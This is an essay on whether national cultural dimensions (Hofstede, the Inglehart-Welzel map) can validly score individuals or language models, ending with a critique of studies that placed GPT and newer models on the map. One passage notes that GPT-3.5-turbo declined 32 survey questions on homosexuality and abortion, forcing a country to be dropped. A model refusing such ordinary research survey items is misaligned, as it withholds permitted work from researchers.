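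A more serious difficulty is that the individual column pools people from all 65 societies, so it still includes the differences between countries. If devout people favoured obedience only because they tend to live in countries where most people are devout and most people favour obedience, the pooled analysis would still find a link between the two. Covariance can be split into between-country and within-country parts, and this split shows that country differences alone could produce the pooled correlations if they made up about a third of the variation in the answers. For many survey questions the share is smaller, as it was in Hofstede's data, so people within a country probably follow the pattern to some extent. But that is an average over many countries, and the pattern could be strong in some and absent in others.

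### The level behind today's map

Inglehart found the axes in country averages, and Nguyen and Ahmad computed theirs the same way before they placed their twelve models. The published map now seems to work differently. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, reproduced the map by following the procedure on the World Values Survey Association's website. They describe these steps:

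1. Take the ten answers of every individual respondent (393,536 responses from 112 countries) and standardise them. Weight the respondents so that each sample matches its country's population.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the individuals and rotate the two main components so that each question loads mostly on one of them.
3. Rescale each person's two scores. The self-expression score becomes 1.81 × score + 0.38, and the secular-rational score becomes 1.61 × score − 0.01.
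4. Average the scores within each country and survey year, then average the years.

The two components explain 39 percent of the variation, the same total as in Inglehart and Welzel's individual-level table. The usual statement that the map's axes come from country averages is true of Inglehart's original discovery and of the main table in the 2005 book but not, according to Tao and colleagues, of the current map, which pools individuals and averages by country only at the end.

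A person's score is a weighted sum of ten answers, so averaging the scores of a country's people gives the same result as scoring the country's average answers with the same weights. The two methods therefore differ only in their weights. Since the same five questions go with each axis at both levels, most countries would probably stay roughly where they are.

The map's formula suits a single respondent better than either of Hofstede's formulas. It takes one person's answers as they stand, without Hofstede's percentages, and its constants are fixed, so nobody has to choose a value for C. But the choice of version matters more for a single respondent, whose coordinates depend on which version of the analysis supplied the weights and the scaling. For example, the position that Nguyen and Ahmad calculated for GPT-4o can't be looked up on the official map.

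Individuals also vary much more than countries do. Component scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the people in the analysis, so after the rescaling the standard deviations are 1.81 and 1.61. Two respondents picked at random from the whole data set would typically be about 3.4 units apart, while Finland and Jordan are about 4 units apart by Tao and colleagues' distances.

This is consistent with Inglehart and Baker, who report that members of different religions within a society differ much less than nations do. Inglehart and Welzel similarly find that university graduates in different countries differ more from each other than from the general public at home. Both findings compare the averages of large groups. A country's Catholics and Protestants can have nearly the same average while individual Catholics are spread widely across the map.

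In its announcement of the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the World Values Survey blurs the distinction between societies and individuals by writing that "human belief systems boil down to" these two dimensions. That is a fair summary of the ten questions when answers are averaged by society, but the two dimensions leave 61 percent of the variation in individual people's answers unexplained.

Countries and single respondents also differ in how missing answers can be filled in. When a country had no result for one of the ten questions, Inglehart and Welzel usually took it from another survey in the same country. In less than 1 percent of cases, they estimated it from countries with similar results on a closely related question. Tao and colleagues left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one question. If a language model declines to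 discuss abortion, there are no other respondents from the same population whose answers a researcher could use instead.

### Whether the values cohere inside countries

To find out whether the questions belong together for people in the same country, researchers fit a factor model to each country separately and compare the results. For person i in country c, the answer to question j is

answer = τ(j,c) + λ(j,c) × value(i,c) + error

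where "value" is the person's position on the underlying dimension, λ is the loading and τ is the answer to expect from someone whose value is zero. Measurement equivalence (or invariance) means that the same model holds everywhere. In its weakest form, the same questions belong to the same dimension in every country. A stricter form requires equal loadings, and the form that researchers usually demand before they compare averages requires equal τ as well.

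Petitions show why τ matters. In a country where people can lose their jobs for signing one, someone with the same values as a Dane will sign less often. The country will then look less self-expressive than it is, because the question partly measures the risk of signing.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested the two axes of the map in this way, along with emancipative values, a newer index that Welzel developed from the self-expression axis. The models fitted poorly, and the measures were not equivalent across countries.

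Boris Sokolov (2018) focused on the index of emancipative values, which Welzel had defended in *Freedom Rising*. The World Values Survey's *Constructing Indices for Secular and Emancipative Values* (2019) refers readers to that book for tests of the index's validity. Welzel's loadings were high, nearly all above 0.7, but Sokolov found that the index was not equivalent across countries or cultural zones and that it mixed several dimensions. One part, "pro-choice values" (the acceptance of abortion, divorce and homosexuality), was equivalent under a less strict test that allows small differences between countries.

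That result fits poorly with the map. Attitudes to abortion and homosexuality go together in the part of Welzel's index that survived. But the map puts them on different axes, which the rotation keeps uncorrelated, so neither axis measures pro-choice values.

### Causes and sums

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), objecting mainly that the tests assume the wrong kind of construct.

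A reflective construct is a cause behind the answers. Several thermometers in a room all respond to the same temperature, so they should agree, and if they don't, some of them are faulty. The factor model above is reflective because the value produces the answers. A formative construct is a sum that its parts define:

score = w₁ × answer 1 + w₂ × answer 2 + … + w₁₀ × answer 10

Household wealth is a formative measure. It consists of the house, the savings and the car, even if people with expensive houses have no more savings than anyone else. Low correlations between the parts are therefore no objection to a formative score. Welzel and Inglehart argue that their measures of values are formative and should be judged by whether they relate to other things as theory predicts. They say a measure may fail to cohere among individuals and still be strongly linked to other characteristics of countries.

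Inglehart and Welzel returned to the argument with Lennart Brunkert and Stefan Kruse in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). This time they argued that equivalence tests often fail because answer scales have ends, which limit how strongly answers can correlate when most people are near one end. Suppose 5 percent of a country's people tolerate homosexuality and 50 percent have signed a petition. Even if every tolerant person has signed, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23. In a country where both figures are 50 percent, it can reach 1. The loadings in the two countries would have to differ, even though everyone understood both questions. Figures this lopsided do occur in practice, since at least 95 percent of the public disapproved of homosexuality in 24 of the 77 societies that Inglehart and Welzel compare.

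Bart Meuleman and colleagues (2022) answered that statistical models for ordered answer categories can deal with this problem. They also objected that correlations with other variables can't prove a score comparable, because calculating them across countries already assumes that it is. For example, if fear of signing petitions lowers the self-expression scores of dictatorships, the scores will correlate with democracy partly because of that fear.

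The arithmetic seems right, and it makes a failed test weaker evidence that people in different countries understand the questions differently. The appeal to formative constructs is less convincing, because Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis to identify the axes and present the high correlations across countries as evidence that cultural variation is "surprisingly coherent". If coherence didn't matter, any ten questions with any weights could form an index, provided it predicted something. They can reasonably reply that they need coherence only across countries, where they have it. But that makes the axes dimensions of countries, so the defence doesn't justify using them to score a person.

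### What a lone score could predict

There is a good case for using country scores as predictors, and same-sex marriage is an example. In the latest surveys available to Inglehart and Welzel, 22 percent of the Dutch disapproved of homosexuality (answers 1 to 5 on the ten-point scale), the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The Netherlands was also the first country to legalise same-sex marriage. Inglehart and Welzel list Germany, Canada and Spain as following, and all three were among the nine countries where fewer than half disapproved.

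They argue that the level of tolerance matters more than recent change. In their hypothetical comparison, tolerance rises from 4 to 8 percent in Nigeria and from 76 to 78 percent in the Netherlands. Nigeria changes more, but only the Netherlands is likely to change its law, because only it has a tolerant majority.

The record is less neat than they suggest. The German court ruling of 2002 upheld registered partnerships, not marriage, and Belgium, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2003, is missing from their list of the most permissive publics. The example also concerns only one of the ten questions. It supports using national averages as predictors, but it doesn't show that adding happiness, trust and petitions to the average improves the prediction. Sokolov's criticism of emancipative values applies here too. When an index mixes several dimensions, its correlation with democracy may come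 from only some of them.

One respondent's answer of 10, the most tolerant, can't be used to predict legislation, because the prediction depends on majorities, elections and parliaments, and she is one voter. Countries with high scores on the whole self-expression axis tend to be democracies, but her own score can't predict a level of democracy, because a person doesn't have one. At best, her score would help someone guess what sort of country she lives in, and a language model doesn't live in a country.

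In virtually every society surveyed, people with a university education lean more towards self-expression than the general public, so a woman who scores well above her compatriots on self-expression is more likely than they are to have a degree. This prediction is legitimate because it is based on comparing people within societies. Making it requires knowing which society she belongs to, since a score that is ordinary in Sweden would be exceptional in Jordan.

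A formative score for a language model would need the same kind of support. Someone would have to add up the ten answers for each of many models and show that the totals predict some other difference between the models, such as the advice they give about family quarrels. Even a strong correlation between self-expression and democracy across countries can't replace that evidence.

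## Scoring individual people on national dimensions

Companies hire and sell to individual people, so management and marketing researchers have long wanted cultural scores for individuals. Some apply formulas designed for countries to one person's answers. Others write new questions designed for individuals.

### A country formula applied to 44,000 people

Schachner (2025), in *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*, scored 44,000 individuals from 54 countries on two dimensions of Minkov's revision of the Hofstede model, Collectivism–Individualism and Monumentalism–Flexibility. Monumentalism–Flexibility combines national differences in how highly people think of themselves, how stable they consider their own character and how willing they are to help others. It is a proposed replacement for Hofstede's long-term orientation, which *A Reconsideration of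 Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018) criticises for lacking theoretical coherence.

Schachner derived his formula from countries by regression. An ordinary linear regression of this kind starts with the score that factor analysis has already given each country. It then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing those scores from the countries' average answers:

country score ≈ b₀ + b₁ × mean answer 1 + b₂ × mean answer 2 + …

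To score a person, the researcher keeps the weights and replaces the means with that person's answers:

person's score = b₀ + b₁ × answer 1 + b₂ × answer 2 + …

Schachner describes this as "imposing the structure of countries on individuals". The method has an advantage over Hofstede's own questionnaire, for which the researcher has to choose the constant. The regression supplies the constant b₀, so a person's score has a fixed position relative to the countries' scores.

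To check the method, Schachner averaged the individual scores within each country and compared the averages with the original country scores. They correlated at 0.98 for Collectivism–Individualism and 0.92 for Monumentalism–Flexibility, and he concludes that the method accurately preserves national differences. It does, but if the formula is linear, the average of people's scores equals the score of their average answers, as it does for the Inglehart–Welzel map. In that case, the correlations measure how well the regression fitted the countries, and they would be just as high if the scores meant nothing for individuals.

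The three invented countries from the first section show how little we can learn from such a check. Their average answers to two questions were (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6). If their country scores are 2, 4 and 6, at least three simple formulas reproduce those scores perfectly but give different scores to the respondent who answered (7,1).

| Formula | Scores of A, B and C | Score of the respondent who answered (7,1) |
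|---|---|---|
| Answer to question 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 7 |
| Answer to question 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 |
| Average of the two answers | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

Depending on the formula, she scores above every country, below every country or level with B, and the country data don't favour any one formula. Real country averages never move together perfectly, so a regression will produce one set of weights. But the more closely the questions move together across countries, the less the country data can determine the weights, and questions form a dimension because they move together. A researcher could test how much this matters by deriving the formula separately from two halves of the countries and checking whether the same people get similar scores.

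### How far people from different countries overlap

Schachner also plotted the distribution of people's scores within each country. The distributions overlapped heavily, which he takes as confirmation that a country's score can't be applied to its individual people.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), differences between countries explain only 16 to 21 percent of the variation in cultural values. For a rough estimate of the overlap this implies, suppose the share is 20 percent and scores follow a bell curve. Take two countries that are clearly different by national standards, one a standard deviation above the average country and the other a standard deviation below. Their curves would still share about 62 percent of their area, and a random person from the lower-scoring country would outscore a random person from the higher-scoring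 one about 24 percent of the time.

The quality of the personal scores depends on whether answers to the questions correlate among people of the same country. Overlap between countries' scores is not evidence either way. Men's and women's heights overlap even though height is a good measure of a person, and random numbers would overlap too.

Schachner argues that national culture is nevertheless a "codebook" for everyone in a country. Presumably he means that compatriots know the same rules for interpreting behaviour, even if their own values differ. That's plausible, but a distribution of people's own scores doesn't test it. A better test would be to ask people what they think their compatriots expect, and see whether their answers match.

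He also suggests using the scores to compare groups within a country, such as ethnic groups or men and women. This is safer than interpreting one person's score, but a difference in total score between men and women could still come from a single question.

*Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) instead measures how closely a person's answers resemble the aggregate answers of their own society. This measure doesn't require the questions to form a dimension among individuals. It would show that the respondent who answered (7,1) is unusual in country B.

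### Personal scores as a commercial product

Schachner is head of research at The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells personal scores. Its *Cultural Compass Report of John Smith* (2026) is an example of a customer's report. Smith, whose home country is France, has scores between 29 and 78 on the six dimensions. The report plots them on the same chart as the scores of France, Finland, Luxembourg and Mexico. The company calculates each personal score from the answers to seven questions and rescales it to run from 0 to 100, like its country scores.

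In its answers to frequently asked questions, the company says that comparing a personal score with a country score is useful only for "didactic reflection". It compares the two to personal income and GDP per capita, which have the same unit but are different things. This analogy is too generous, because a person's income means something on its own, and everyone's income adds up to roughly the income of the country. Hofstede's original power distance questions hardly correlate among individuals, so they don't give a personal score comparable to a person's income. The company's seven questions may work better, but rescaling them to the range of the country scores can't improve them.

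The rest of the report goes beyond reflection by picking out the three preferences on which Smith differs most from each country and warning him how he may react there. As a manager in Finland, for example, he may be upset when subordinates contradict him in public. That warning assumes that the gap between his score and Finland's predicts his behaviour, yet the company tells him not to take this comparison too seriously.

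### Hofstede's letter about Migliore

In 2011, the journal *Cross Cultural Management* published an article by Laura Ann Migliore on personality and Hofstede's dimensions. She had surveyed 216 people in the United States and India and related their answers to the Big Five, the broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. Hofstede complained to the editor, who published his letter in *Hofstede and Migliore*, with replies from Migliore and the issue's guest editors, Chudzikowski, Fink and Mayrhofer (2011).

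Hofstede repeated his warning that the dimensions are meaningless for individuals. He added that Migliore's 216 respondents were a sample of two for a cross-cultural study, because they came from only two countries. Any two measures that differ between two countries correlate at exactly +1 or −1, because a straight line always fits two points. Migliore had also drawn conclusions about cultural change from absolute country scores, which Hofstede said have no meaning.

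The sample-of-two objection is valid for claims about countries but not for claims about people. For those, 216 respondents are a reasonable start if the researcher analyses each country separately. The critic's other point, that the questions don't form a scale among people, is the obstacle to such claims.

(Hofstede also blamed the confusion on American culture, which he said has no concept of society. Explaining the errors of individual authors by their nationality comes close to the mistake he was complaining about. Brewer and Venaik find similar slips in his books, such as the statement that children in large power distance situations are expected to obey their parents.)

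Migliore agreed with him in principle but thought "meaningless" was too absolute. She cited a study by Hofstede and the psychologist Robert McCrae, which found that each of the Big Five traits was associated with at least one cultural dimension. But they found those associations between countries, and expecting the same among individuals for that reason is the ecological fallacy.

The guest editors argued more convincingly that if people acquire their personality and values at the same time, in childhood, the two should be somewhat related in individuals. Migliore had found small but statistically significant correlations between a few of the traits and a few of the dimensions. The editors asked whether they should have rejected her paper just because Hofstede had declared such correlations meaningless, and wrote a mock rejection letter to show how odd that would have looked.

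Small correlations don't show that the dimensions exist in individuals. Suppose a power distance score is the sum of four unrelated questions that vary equally, and only one of them correlates with extraversion, at 0.3. The total will then correlate with extraversion at 0.15, which is statistically significant in a sample of 216. Someone who saw only the total might report a link between extraversion and power distance, even though only one question is related to extraversion.

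The disagreement was also narrower than it sounds in the letters. Chudzikowski and colleagues accepted that scholars should not use published country scores for organisations, professions or other smaller groups.

### CVSCALE and its borrowed names

Yoo, Donthu and Lenartowicz (2011) wrote their own questionnaire instead of using the country formula. It is called CVSCALE, and its 26 items measure five dimensions in individuals, which are named after Hofstede's. They report that the scale has adequate reliability and validity and works across samples and countries.

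In *Young consumers in cultural context*, Bartosik-Purgat, Rakowska and Grzegorczyk (2026) combined CVSCALE with other research to produce 28 statements, which respondents agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. The power distance statements concern unequal decision-making and the social distance between people of higher and lower status. Two of IBM's three power distance questions were about conditions at work. Someone who believes in equality but has an autocratic boss would score low on the new scale, but her answers to those two questions would count as evidence of high power distance.

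Writing new questions is a sensible way to measure people, and there is some evidence that CVSCALE works. In *Invariant effect of individual cultural orientations*, Yoo and Shin (2017) correlated its five dimensions with 33 other variables in two countries, and most of the 165 correlations were similar in both. The adapted scale had more mixed results when Bartosik-Purgat and colleagues gave it to 668 students in Poland, South Korea and the United States. Masculinity and indulgence held up well across the three countries, but individualism and uncertainty avoidance were weaker.

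The scale uses Hofstede's names for its dimensions, but it may not measure the same things. The obvious test would be to average people's scores in each of several dozen countries and check whether the averages correspond to the national scores. Two or three countries are far too few. Bartosik-Purgat and colleagues found that their students often differed from the national averages, and attribute this to young people's faster adoption of global trends and new media. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the new questions measured something other than Hofstede's dimensions, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

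Among the adapted scales, the one for individualism seems to fit its name least well. It measures, among other things, how far people put their own interests before the group's. But *Individualism-Collectivism* (2026), which reconstructs the dimension for societies, finds that more individualist societies are not more selfish and do not have more competitive values. A person who always puts herself first may therefore score high on individualism because of a trait that doesn't distinguish individualist countries from collectivist ones.

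In 2004, Hofstede's collaborator Michael Bond and colleagues argued that factors at different levels should always have different labels. *Measuring personal cultural orientations* comes closer to this rule. It replaces Hofstede's five factors with ten "personal cultural orientations" and measures them with 40 new questions. A post on Hofstede's website, *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, takes a similar position even on scales for countries. It objects to giving the newer dimensions of Minkov and Kaasa the same names as Hofstede's.

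CVSCALE therefore provides only weak support for placing one respondent among countries. It may measure personal values well, but a person's scores should be compared with other people's scores, and they share only the dimension names with the national scores.

### When the two levels share a structure

Applying a country formula to individuals would be easier to defend if the questions formed the same pattern at both levels, but some researchers assume they don't. Brewer and Venaik report that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who developed a widely used survey of values, holds that one set of principles organises the norms of societies and another organises the motives of individuals. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) follow this approach. They gave his survey to business managers and professionals in 50 societies and calculated one set of scores on dimensions for individuals and another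 on dimensions for societies.

The difference between levels is itself something researchers can measure. A common statistic is Tucker's coefficient of congruence. If x stands for the loadings of the questions among individuals and y for their loadings among countries, then

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

A φ of 1 means that the loadings have the same proportions at both levels, and a common rule of thumb counts anything above about 0.95 as a match. In the invented example, both questions load at 1 across countries, but within countries one loads at 1 and the other at −1. The numerator is (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, so φ is 0.

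On some real scales, the individual and country loadings match much more closely. For GLOBE's uncertainty avoidance questions, the loadings within and between societies give a φ of 0.995. For the Inglehart–Welzel map, using the five questions on each axis, φ is 0.999 for the traditional axis and 0.996 for the survival axis, although the individual loadings come from people pooled across countries. These scales and the belief in a zero-sum game, which had one set of loadings at both levels, are the best cases for applying a country dimension to individuals.

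But a high φ is easy to get, because φ ignores the overall size of the loadings. Dividing all the individual loadings by ten would leave it unchanged. It also tends to be high whenever all the loadings are positive, so it mostly detects questions whose loadings change sign or fall to near zero. On GLOBE's scale, for example, the between-society loadings imply a reliability of about 0.90 for the total score, but the within-society loadings imply only about 0.50, so half of the variation in individuals' scores would come from something other than the shared dimension. That may be acceptable for comparing large groups, but not for telling a manager how she differs from her neighbour.

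In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) defend country dimensions in general, much as Welzel and Inglehart defended the map's axes, by arguing that researchers construct them to explain differences between societies and that they need no single underlying factor. On this view, a person's score doesn't estimate any trait she has, which makes Schachner's formula hard to justify.

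Splitting the dimensions into narrower components may be more promising. Minkov and Schachner (2024), in *Relationships between Big Five personality traits and individual-level cultural components*, analysed six such components of the revised model across individuals: conformism, social ascendancy, exclusionism, self-esteem, self-stability and generosity. A person can have self-esteem or be generous, but it is much less clear that she can have a level of Monumentalism–Flexibility.

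### Conditions for scoring a single respondent

These cases suggest six conditions for scoring a single respondent, whether a person or a language model, on a country dimension. If the first condition isn't met, the score is invalid even if the other five are.

1. The questions correlate in the expected directions among respondents of the same kind. For people, that means people within a country. For models, it means a large number of models. Repeated answers from one model under varied conditions can show only how that model's answers vary, and evidence from people doesn't carry over to models at all.

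2. The correlations are strong enough for an individual score. The usual alpha of 0.7 is a minimum, and many researchers would want more before making decisions about one person. Asking a model the same question a thousand times makes its average answer more precise, but it doesn't make unrelated questions related.

3. The respondent answers every question, and the questions make sense for it. A model has no boss to be afraid of, so a researcher would have to establish what its answer refers to.

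4. The formula fixes the weights and the constant in advance. Schachner's regression and the published map formula do this, but Hofstede's questionnaire doesn't. Other weights that reproduce the country scores equally well should also give the respondent roughly the same score.

5. The score predicts something else about respondents of that kind, and does so better than the best single question. For a person this might be how she reacts to an order she disagrees with, and for a model, the advice it gives to someone in that position.

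6. Any comparison with a country uses the spread of answers among its people as well as their average. To call a respondent typical of Sweden, a researcher has to show that her answers, taken question by question, would be ordinary among Swedes. If a model is supposed to represent a whole population instead, the spread of its answers has to resemble the spread among real people.

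## Five GPT models placed on the Inglehart–Welzel map

Much of the later work that places language models on the cultural map copies the method of one study by Tao, Viberg and colleagues. The 2023 version, *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs*, placed OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 among the countries. The version published in the journal PNAS Nexus in September 2024 added GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have since superseded all five, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before the researchers had finished testing it.

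### From ten answers to two coordinates

The countries' positions come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey (95 countries and territories in the waves used) with the European Values Study (47). Thirty took part in both, so the combined data cover 112. Tao and colleagues ran their component analysis on individual respondents, about 3,500 per country, surveyed between 2005 and 2022, and calculated positions for 107 countries.

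Tao and colleagues gave each model a description of the respondent, followed by one of the map's ten questions. The basic description was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Each question came with instructions to reply with only a number or an option and to give no reasons. They adjusted these instructions until the models reliably followed them. They set the temperature to 0, so that a model would nearly always give its most likely answer, and asked each question once per description.

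Nine of the ten descriptions combined "average", "typical" or no adjective with "human being", "person" or "individual", and the tenth was "a world citizen". GPT-3 was given only the basic description, because OpenAI withdrew the model too early to test the others. The position of each of the other four models is therefore based on a hundred answers, ten to each question.

The answers became coordinates in four steps:

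1. For each question, subtract the average human answer from the model's answer and divide by the standard deviation among the human respondents.
2. Multiply the ten results by the ten weights for an axis and add them up. Do this once for each axis.
3. Rescale the two sums with the constants that the World Values Survey uses for its own map.
4. Repeat this for every description and average the resulting positions.

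In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) write the first two steps as z = (x − μ) / σ and s = Wz. Here μ and σ are the human averages and standard deviations, W holds the weights, and x is the list of the model's ten answers, the only term that comes from the model.

Changing a single answer can move a model a long way on the map. The trust question, for example, has two options. If a quarter of the human respondents say most people can be trusted, the standard deviation is 0.43, so switching answers changes z by about 2.3. Inglehart and Welzel's loadings for individuals imply a weight of very roughly 0.25 for this question, so the switch would move a model about one unit along the self-expression axis (2.3 × 0.25 × 1.81). If the model switched under only three of the ten descriptions, its average position would move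 by 0.3. By comparison, one person changing their answer in a sample of 3,500 would move their country by 0.0003.

### Where the models landed

In the early version, which used only the basic description, GPT-4 was closest to Andorra and Finland, at a distance of 0.36 from each. Germany (0.50), the Netherlands (0.54) and Switzerland (0.57) came next. The most distant countries included Jordan (4.24), Libya (4.15) and Yemen (4.03). All five models in the published version likewise resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

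GPT-4's general region on the map is more certain than which countries are its nearest neighbours. Its five nearest countries all lie within 0.57 units of it, and a different answer about trust would have moved it further than that. The gap of about 4 units between GPT-4 and Jordan is much more reliable, because several answers would have to change to close it.

Nguyen and Ahmad give the average position of the GPT models in the published study as 3.35 on the self-expression axis and 0.50 on the secular-rational one. The first number looks too high. The average respondent in the pooled data scores zero on both components, which becomes 0.38 and −0.01 after rescaling. A model at the reported average position would be about 3 units from that point. But the average distance from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the countries was only 2.39, 2.84 and 2.53, and a point can't be further from the centre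 of a set of countries than its average distance to them. Unless the two added models were much further out, or the centre of the countries is well away from the average respondent, these distances are more reliable than the reported position.

The three early models were at similar places on the self-expression axis but differed more on the traditional–secular axis. GPT-3.5 was much more secular than GPT-3, and GPT-4 fell between them. Tao and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, since OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of its answers and added automatic rule-based rewards for GPT-4. That is possible, but the three models also differed in many other ways.

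Some of the variation may come from the questions. One asks how proud respondents are of their nationality, but "an average human being" has no nationality. Another asks what the aims of "this country" should be, without naming a country, and a third asks whether the respondent has ever signed a petition. A model will pick an option anyway because the instructions require one, and the formula will score it.

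### The spread around a dot

A country's dot and a model's dot look the same on the map, but there are different things behind them.

| Source of spread | A country | A GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Different respondents | Large: standard deviations of about 1.8 and 1.6 units in the pooled data | None, since there is one model |
| Different descriptions of the respondent | None, since people answer as themselves | Ten descriptions, averaged |
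| Asking again | Unknown, since each person answers once | Almost none at temperature 0 |
| Different languages | Interviews mostly in local languages | English only |

The spread around Finland's dot reflects disagreement among Finns. It is wide, but the dot's position is precise, because even with only 1,000 respondents, chance would typically move a country's dot by about 0.06 units (1.81 / √1000). The spread around GPT-4o's dot measures how much its answers change when the prompt calls it a person rather than an individual. A small spread would mean that the model is insensitive to those words, not that it represents a population whose members agree.

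A researcher therefore can't use overlap between the two spreads to test whether a model differs from Finland. The model also can't represent all Finns, because a temperature of 0 suppresses the distribution of answers needed for that comparison.

That setting also distorts the average. Suppose a model gives "most people can be trusted" a probability of 60 percent. At temperature 0 it will give that answer every time, so it scores like a country where everyone trusts other people. By the rough weight used earlier, a real country where 60 percent of people gave that answer would score about 0.4 units lower on the self-expression axis. The distortion can go either way, because a model that gave the answer a probability of 40 percent would score like a country where nobody trusts anyone. But if a model's most likely answers are mostly the liberal ones, the method will make it look more liberal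 than a population whose answers are split in the same proportions.

Averaging over Tao and colleagues' ten descriptions does little about this, and it can't remove a tendency that all ten share. Nguyen and Ahmad found such a tendency when they varied the tone of their prompts, as both the friendly and the combative versions moved the models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values compared with the neutral ones. The ten descriptions also aren't all synonyms, since a "world citizen" is presumably less proud of any nation than an "average person".

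The word "average" raises a further problem because it can turn a question about values into a question of fact. A model that followed the instruction literally and predicted the survey results accurately would land near 0.38 and −0.01, the position of the average respondent, well away from Finland. GPT-4's position could therefore reflect a tendency to give Finnish-looking answers or an inaccurate prediction of how people answer. Three of the ten descriptions contain the word "average" and three more contain "typical". Comparing these six with the other four would help show whether the models treated the wording as a request for a prediction, but averaging all ten hides any difference.

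The prompt language also adds to the spread. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 items from the World Values Survey to four models (GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama) in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. A dot based on English prompts therefore shows a model's position when it is used in English, and the same model might have a different position in Chinese.

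### What a move on the map measures

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country. Tao and colleagues changed the description to, for example, "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They did this for all 107 countries and measured the distance from each new position to the country's real one. They compared this with the distance between the same country and the model's single position when the prompt named no country. The average distances in the early version were as follows.

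| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.84 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 1.01 |

In the published version, naming the country moved GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to that country's position on the map for 71 to 81 percent of countries. GPT-3 also moved closer for 80.4 percent of countries, but by a much smaller distance.

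For Jordan, GPT-4's distance fell from 4.24 to 1.52, but it fell only from 3.64 to 3.30 for Georgia and from 2.92 to 2.82 for Ukraine. The distance stayed the same or grew for 22.5 percent of countries, including South Korea, where it rose from 2.23 to 2.58, and Taiwan, where it rose from 2.42 to 2.71. GPT-4's answers were less like those of South Koreans when the prompt told it to answer as an average South Korean than when the prompt mentioned no country. A stereotype could cause this, but the distance doesn't show in which direction the answers were wrong.

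These moves do not seem to be changes in what the model values. The prompt asks for the average answer of Jordanians, which anyone can look up in the survey. A sociologist who knows Jordan well could fill in the questionnaire as the average Jordanian does without changing her own mind about God. If she did this for 107 countries, the distances would measure how well she knew their average answers, and GPT-4's distances can be read the same way. A simple way to check this would be to ask the model directly how Jordanians answer each question. If those answers gave roughly the same position as the role-play, the moves could be explained without reference to values.

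Tao and colleagues compare the prompted positions only with the model's own default, which is too easy a test of knowledge. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4 sits beside Finland, near one edge of the map and far from most countries. A model that ignored the country's name and always gave the world's average answers would also get closer to many countries, perhaps most, than GPT-4's default does. That constant guess would be a fairer baseline. Another option would be to check whether the model puts the 107 countries in roughly the right arrangement.

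The results make it less likely that GPT-4's default position comes only from ignorance of the world. When the prompt named Jordan, the model's answers moved much closer to Jordanian ones, so it had encoded, at least roughly, that many people are religious and disapprove of abortion. Its answers didn't reflect this when the prompt asked it to respond as an average human being. Something else, such as training to give answers that its developers or raters found acceptable, seems to determine the default. The default is therefore worth studying, whether or not "values" is the right word for it.

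Eren and colleagues repeated the cultural prompting study on five models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of gpt-oss. They found the same general lean, and naming a country again helped. They then used a program called DSPy to search automatically for prompts that reduced the distance to a country's position. In most settings, these prompts worked better than the handwritten ones.

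This is useful for someone who wants text suited to a particular audience. But the search uses the map position as its target, so a model that ends up close to Jordan shows that the program found a suitable prompt. Because the prompt was tuned to the ten questions, the distance on them is weak evidence about anything else. A broader test would check whether the tuned prompt also brings the model closer to Jordanians on questions the search didn't use.

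(Refusals cause trouble here too. GPT-3.5-turbo declined 32 of the country-specific questions on homosexuality and abortion, and Tao and colleagues had to drop its position for Libya. They say that it refused the question about homosexuality under all ten descriptions, but they count only two refusals on that question and thirty on abortion, so they probably mean abortion.)

### Twenty-five newer models

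On 25 June 2026 The Economist published a map showing 25 models from American, Chinese and European developers. According to Il Post's Italian news report *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), 24 of them were in the self-expression half. The exception was Talkie, which was trained on texts published before 1931, and even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were beyond Sweden, the country furthest towards self-expression. According to Newstream's Czech report *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular nation. The magazine asked the models its questions in English.

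So the lean that Tao and colleagues found in 2023 also appears in newer models. Newstream quotes The Economist as saying that the models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. That is striking if a model is like a country, but much less so if it is like a person. Sweden's position on the map is an average, so if Swedes' scores are spread fairly evenly around it, about half of them are beyond it too. Many people in other countries are as well, because individuals vary far more than national averages do. A model can also pass Sweden just by always giving its most likely answer, since this turns a majority view into a unanimous one.

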